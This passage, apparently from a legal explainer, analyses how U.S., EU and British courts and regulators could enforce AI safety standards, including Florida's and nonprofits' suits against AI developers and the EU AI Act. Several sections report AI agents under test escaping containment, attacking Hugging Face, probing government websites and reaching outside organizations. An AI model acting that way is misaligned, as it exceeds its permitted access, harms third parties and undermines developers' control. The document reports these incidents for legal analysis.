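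After LabMD, the FTC wrote more specific security orders. Andrew Smith, who then ran its consumer protection bureau, wrote in January 2020 that the new orders listed particular safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training. Assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC could reject a company's choice of assessor.

The federal rules of procedure also make it harder for a judge to order a company to follow an outside standard. An injunction must describe the required acts in reasonable detail, "and not by referring to the complaint or other document." Florida has a similar rule for its state courts. Judges don't always apply this requirement strictly, as the Domino's order shows, but a careful judge would copy the standard's relevant requirements into the order.

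An order to follow the AI RMF would probably be as unenforceable as the order against LabMD, since NIST leaves each organization to decide how much testing is enough. Larkfield's own framework might contain a firmer promise, such as an outside test before every release. But if the judge ordered Larkfield to follow its framework, the company could change its duties by publishing a new version. The judge would do better to order Larkfield to give a named tester 30 days' access to each model before release, because the tester's records would show whether Larkfield had complied.

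### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts under the state's consumer protection act and the law of negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence and made children dependent on it.

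Florida argues that its courts have power over OpenAI's nonprofit parent partly because the parent publishes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave.

OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida had cited a federal children's privacy law, but the judge ruled that this did not give a federal court jurisdiction over the state's consumer claims.

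On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The table shows how the rule against vague orders applies to his main requests.

| What Florida wants | Is it definite enough? | OpenAI's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent guardrails | No, unless the judge specifies the guardrails and who checks them | A Florida court would be controlling development for users everywhere |
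| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Yes, if the judge specifies how OpenAI must check ages | Minors have a right to receive information |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes, since federal rules already describe consent in detail | OpenAI already complies |
| No false claims about ChatGPT's safety | Only if the judge lists the claims | Some of the claims are opinions |
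| No first-person language or other human-like features | Partly, since a ban on "I" is clear but "human-like" is not | The state would be dictating what ChatGPT writes |

The request to halt new models also fits poorly with the lawsuit. A temporary injunction normally protects the plaintiff until trial on the claims it has brought. Florida's June complaint is mostly about ChatGPT and its users, while the motion relies on later incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack government websites. The complaint did allege inadequate safety testing, which connects it somewhat to the motion, but it did not ask for a halt to new models.

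Florida also needs to show that it will probably win and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. Courts often relax the second requirement when a state sues under a statute that authorizes injunctions. Even so, judges hesitate to stop a company's plans before trial. In March 2025 a federal judge refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company because he had not met the "high burden" for an early injunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). She let his suit continue.

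Free speech is a bigger obstacle to some court orders than to others. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier an injunction against Snapchat because Florida's law restricting children's social media accounts was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). A few months later, an appeals court let the state enforce the law while litigation continued. A ban on minors using ChatGPT raises much the same issue. A First Amendment defense would be much weaker against an order to keep unreleased models off the internet, because that order regulates how OpenAI secures its computers.

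OpenAI has also argued, in suits over the Florida State University shooting, that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the Highlands County judge agreed, Florida would lose its two product liability counts but could keep the others.

Florida's lawyers also point out that OpenAI has publicly supported slowing down. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote. This is a good answer if OpenAI argues that slowing down is impossible. But a company can support a slowdown that covers the whole industry without agreeing to an order that applies only to it.

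### OpenAI's pause

Three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI had voluntarily stopped training its latest models, shortly after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

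On October 23, OpenAI announced it had resumed training its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Under an injunction, it would have needed the judge's permission to resume, or proof that it had met the judge's conditions.

The episode helps both sides. Courts don't usually reject a request for an injunction just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since the defendant could start again, as OpenAI did within a month. But OpenAI can now argue that its new security has reduced the danger. The judge could also use OpenAI's changes as a guide to what a workable order could contain. If OpenAI can train its models without internet access, it would have difficulty arguing that an order requiring this is impossible to follow.

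The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation.

### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI made a broader request, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups allege that the companies violated the UCL by endangering public health and disrupting people's use of their property, including their computers. That allegation closely resembles California's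 definition of a nuisance. If a judge found that developing these models was a nuisance, it could also be an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's November registration statement that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Anthropic has good reason to give investors that warning, but the nonprofits can present it as an admission.

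The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property, as the UCL requires of private parties. They claim they diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers of the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court ruled that an association could sue under the UCL after spending staff time to counter a health insurer's policy, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts have become stricter about this kind of claim, which may be one reason the nonprofits sued in state court.

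It will be harder to prove that a catastrophe is close enough for a judge to act. The nonprofits list past intrusions, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. These show that companies keep losing control of their agents, but neither was a catastrophe. The executives' warnings do describe disasters, but they are undated predictions. Lawyers were already skeptical of such suits before this one, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

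The evidence would therefore better support an order about containing agents than a freeze on all new models. A freeze would also leave every developer outside the lawsuit free to continue.

The companies will probably argue that the legislature has already decided how to regulate them. California courts can decline to grant relief under the UCL if it would involve them in complex policy, and Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill before signing SB 53. But California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it forbids the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, but that does not mean it permits whatever the framework allows.

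The suit is at its earliest stage, and there appears to have been no ruling on any of these points.

### Has a settlement with an AI company named a framework?

No published settlement seems to require an AI developer to follow the AI RMF or its own frontier safety framework. Private settlements are hard to check. The terms of Character.AI's settlements with bereaved families, for example, are confidential. Of the agreements with developers, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general comes closest, but it requires review by an internal committee and does not hold the models to an outside standard.

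The FTC has imposed testing duties on a company that used AI. In December 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such technology for security for five years and to test and monitor any similar system it adopted later. The order appears to set its own testing rules instead of adopting an existing framework.

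A frontier framework could become part of a settlement fairly easily. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, so a consent decree might require OpenAI to follow specified parts of them and pay an outside assessor to check that it does. OpenAI might prefer this to a trial because it would help choose the terms.

### Should judges set technical safety terms?

Supporters of these suits argue that AI companies should answer to the same laws as everyone else. The Electronic Privacy Information Center writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption." A judge can also act while politicians disagree. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," as Condon reported, but a judge does not need his approval to order a company to stop breaking state law. An order also burdens only a company that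 has given a court some reason to intervene, and the judge can change it as the technology changes.

Judges can also get expert help. When Microsoft settled the federal government's antitrust case, the 2002 judgment created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code. The committee monitored Microsoft until 2011. Such committees partly address the Eleventh Circuit's concern about judges running companies, because a judge can leave daily supervision to the experts.

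Critics reply that a judge learns about an industry from two sets of lawyers arguing over one company's conduct, while an agency writing a regulation has to invite comments from everyone it would affect. They add that judges in Florida and California could give OpenAI conflicting instructions. A requirement that made sense when a judge wrote it could also prevent a company from adopting better safety measures later.

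State courts also disagree about how far public nuisance law can go. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it did not want courts to decide policy questions that belong to the legislature. But in 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. California, where the nonprofits and the state have sued, is therefore one of the more favorable states for public nuisance claims.

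The critics' case is weaker when a judge enforces a precise standard that experts have already written, as in the Domino's and Wyndham cases, than it is for frontier AI, where experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. A judge could order OpenAI to train its models without internet access and have an outside engineer confirm that it complied. But an order to release only safe models would require the judge to answer a scientific question that the industry has not settled.

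## How do European and British courts treat standards and codes of practice?

Unlike American states, which adopt outside standards one statute at a time, the European Union has used a general method since 1985, and it now applies to AI. A law sets the requirements a product must meet, such as being safe for children to play with. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks one of three private standards bodies to write a **harmonized standard** containing the technical details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a product made to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

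A manufacturer can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. That is usually slower and more expensive, so most manufacturers follow the standard.

### Crushed stone under a Dublin youth center

James Elliott Construction built a youth center in Ballymun, a Dublin suburb. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the building became unusable. The builder repaired it for €1.55 million, then sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the crushed stone beneath it. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The builder argued that Irish Asphalt had broken terms that Irish law adds to sales contracts, which require goods to be of reasonable quality and fit for their purpose.

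Ireland's Supreme Court thought the builder should win under Irish law, according to *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. But a harmonized standard for construction materials covered the stone, so the judges first asked the EU's highest court what effect the standard had.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the Commission had published its reference. The court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in a contract dispute. The Irish court could decide for itself what counted as proof that the stone was bad. The presumption did not settle whether the stone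 was fit for its purpose, because the EU had created it to let goods cross borders freely, not to determine whether a buyer got what it paid for.

An AI company could therefore satisfy European regulators by following a harmonized standard and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer. National courts could treat the standard as evidence, much as American courts would.

### Who can read the standard?

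Standards bodies raise money by selling copies of their standards. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonized standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The nonprofits won on appeal at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). The judges relied on *James Elliott* and reasoned that if the standards are part of EU law, people have to be able to find out what they require. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, calls the ruling a landmark.

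The ruling should help people injured by AI because their lawyers could read harmonized standards for free. The lawyers still have to buy ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, because it is not a harmonized standard.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same method. Under *Article 40*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, AI systems that follow a harmonized standard are presumed to comply. This applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

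The standards for high-risk systems are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason lawmakers postponed many of the duties themselves in July 2026. The duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported. The boiler code became law quickly because it already existed when states wanted it, whereas the EU wrote the law first and has had to wait for the standards.

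Developers of general-purpose models got no such postponement. Their duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. No harmonized standard for these models seems to exist yet, so a code of practice is used instead.

### What does signing the code give a company?

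Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk," which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents, and the code explains how. A signatory has to write a safety framework and follow it, normally use outside evaluators, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Each company still writes its own framework, as under SB 53, but the code specifies much more of what goes into it.

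Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2025, xAI agreed to the safety chapter only. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) describes Meta, which refused to sign, as the one notable exception among leading Western developers.

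Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI, because signing the code changes only how a company proves it has met them. A signatory can rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonized standard is available. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

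The code gives weaker protection than a harmonized standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity. Departing from the code is not in itself an offense, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission can ask why the company once considered the missing precaution necessary.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and ask a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. Before August the Commission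 depended on companies' goodwill, and it spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June.

Lawyers disagree about how much further the powers go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, says it can do so. The act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. Benifei is therefore right that the power exists, although the Commission ultimately enforces it through a fine, as Scannell says.

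During talks over a systemic risk, a developer may offer to take particular precautions, and the Commission can also issue a decision that makes the offer binding. This decision resembles an American consent decree, except that a regulator issues it instead of a court. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Does the act cover a model that escapes during testing?

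OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face has given the Commission its first hard case, along with an incident in which an Anthropic model under test gained access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Separately, Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution site.

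The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. On December 6, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organization based in the EU.

The companies' strongest defense is probably that the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. OpenAI's models were unreleased and being tested.

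The Commission has several answers, none of them conclusive:

- It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The code takes the same approach, but the code cannot widen the act.
- It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.
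- The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is certainly a real company. But the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape doesn't fit that well.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, describes a reading in which the exemption covers work done before a company puts a system into service, and a company can put a system into service by giving it to its own staff. On that reading, the exemption is strongest for a model that OpenAI was only evaluating before it escaped, and much weaker for one that its engineers already relied on for their work. Pistillo treats the question as open, and no court has ruled on it.

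The investigators may try to avoid the problem. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both companies already have other models on the European market, so they cannot argue that the act doesn't apply to them at all.

### When can a court presume that software is defective?

Injured people cannot collect the Commission's fines, but they can seek compensation under the laws each member country must pass to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or the developer's. This settles, at least in general, a question American courts still disagree about. People can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property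 and lost personal data without proving carelessness.

She does have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Because that is hard with complicated software, the directive requires courts to make certain presumptions, which the company can then rebut:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence that a court ordered it to produce | A defect |
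| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causation is likely | Whichever of the two she cannot prove |

The second row works much like negligence per se. Under both, skipping a step in a voluntary standard, or in a company's own safety framework, doesn't count unless it also breaks a law. Many of the most useful rules, those for high-risk AI, will not apply until at least December 2027.

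Suppose the hospital in the Larkfield example were in Germany. The patient could argue that skipping the outside test violated Larkfield's duty under the AI Act to evaluate its model. Larkfield would reply, as it would under SB 53, that lawmakers wrote that duty to prevent harm on a large scale. She may have a better chance under the directive in the table's first row. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order Larkfield to hand over its test records, and if Larkfield doesn't comply, the court will presume a defect. The directive also bars Larkfield from reducing its liability by blaming the criminal if a defect contributed to the harm.

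Voluntary documents still matter when none of the presumptions applies. The court has to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a standard can help show that. Following a voluntary standard is not a complete defense, because compliance excuses a company only if a legal requirement caused the defect, and a voluntary standard is not a legal requirement.

The directive also may not cover everything a chatbot writes. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because of a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when the writer meant minutes. A developer could argue that its chatbot's advice is likewise information, while the plaintiff would blame the design of the software that produced it. The federal judge in the Character.AI case made a similar distinction between an app and the ideas in its conversations.

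### Noise in British knitting factories

Stephanie Baker worked in the English knitting industry and lost some of her hearing. She and other workers were allegedly exposed to noise averaging between 85 and 90 decibels over a working day, according to Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work*. A 1972 Department of Employment code of practice recommended a limit of 90. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, noise at 90 decibels carries about 3.2 times as much energy as noise at 85. Binding regulations with a lower threshold took effect only in 1990.

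The Court of Appeal found the employers liable from 1978, reasoning that by then they could have used a British Standard published in 1976 to work out the risk below 90 decibels. The employers won by three votes to two in the UK Supreme Court in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains that the majority treated the code as clear official guidance that a reasonable employer could rely on until the late 1980s.

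Two larger companies received less protection. They remained liable from 1985 because the trial judge had found that by the early 1980s they understood the danger better than the average employer. This follows from *Stokes*, a 1968 English decision that all five justices accepted. Under *Stokes*, an employer may follow a recognized practice unless it is clearly bad, but it has to keep up with new knowledge. An employer that knows more than most may have to take "more than the average or standard precautions."

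*Baker* is compatible with *The T.J. Hooper*, though the two decisions appear to conflict. The tug company relied on what its competitors did, while the knitting companies relied on advice from a government department with no stake in their costs. Still, the *Baker* majority let that advice protect the employers more than American courts usually would, since under the Restatement even obeying a statute is only evidence of reasonable care. The employers probably also benefited because judges, not juries, decide almost all British injury claims.

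Parliament can give a code more force. Under a 1974 statute, if a company on trial for a safety offense did not follow an officially approved code, it must show that it met the legal requirement some other way. The 1972 noise code did not have that status, and neither does the voluntary AI cybersecurity code that the British government published in January 2025.

A small British company that followed the 2025 code could cite *Baker* if someone sued it over a security failure. OpenAI or Anthropic would have much more trouble relying on it, because they know more about their models from their own tests than the government knew when it wrote the code.
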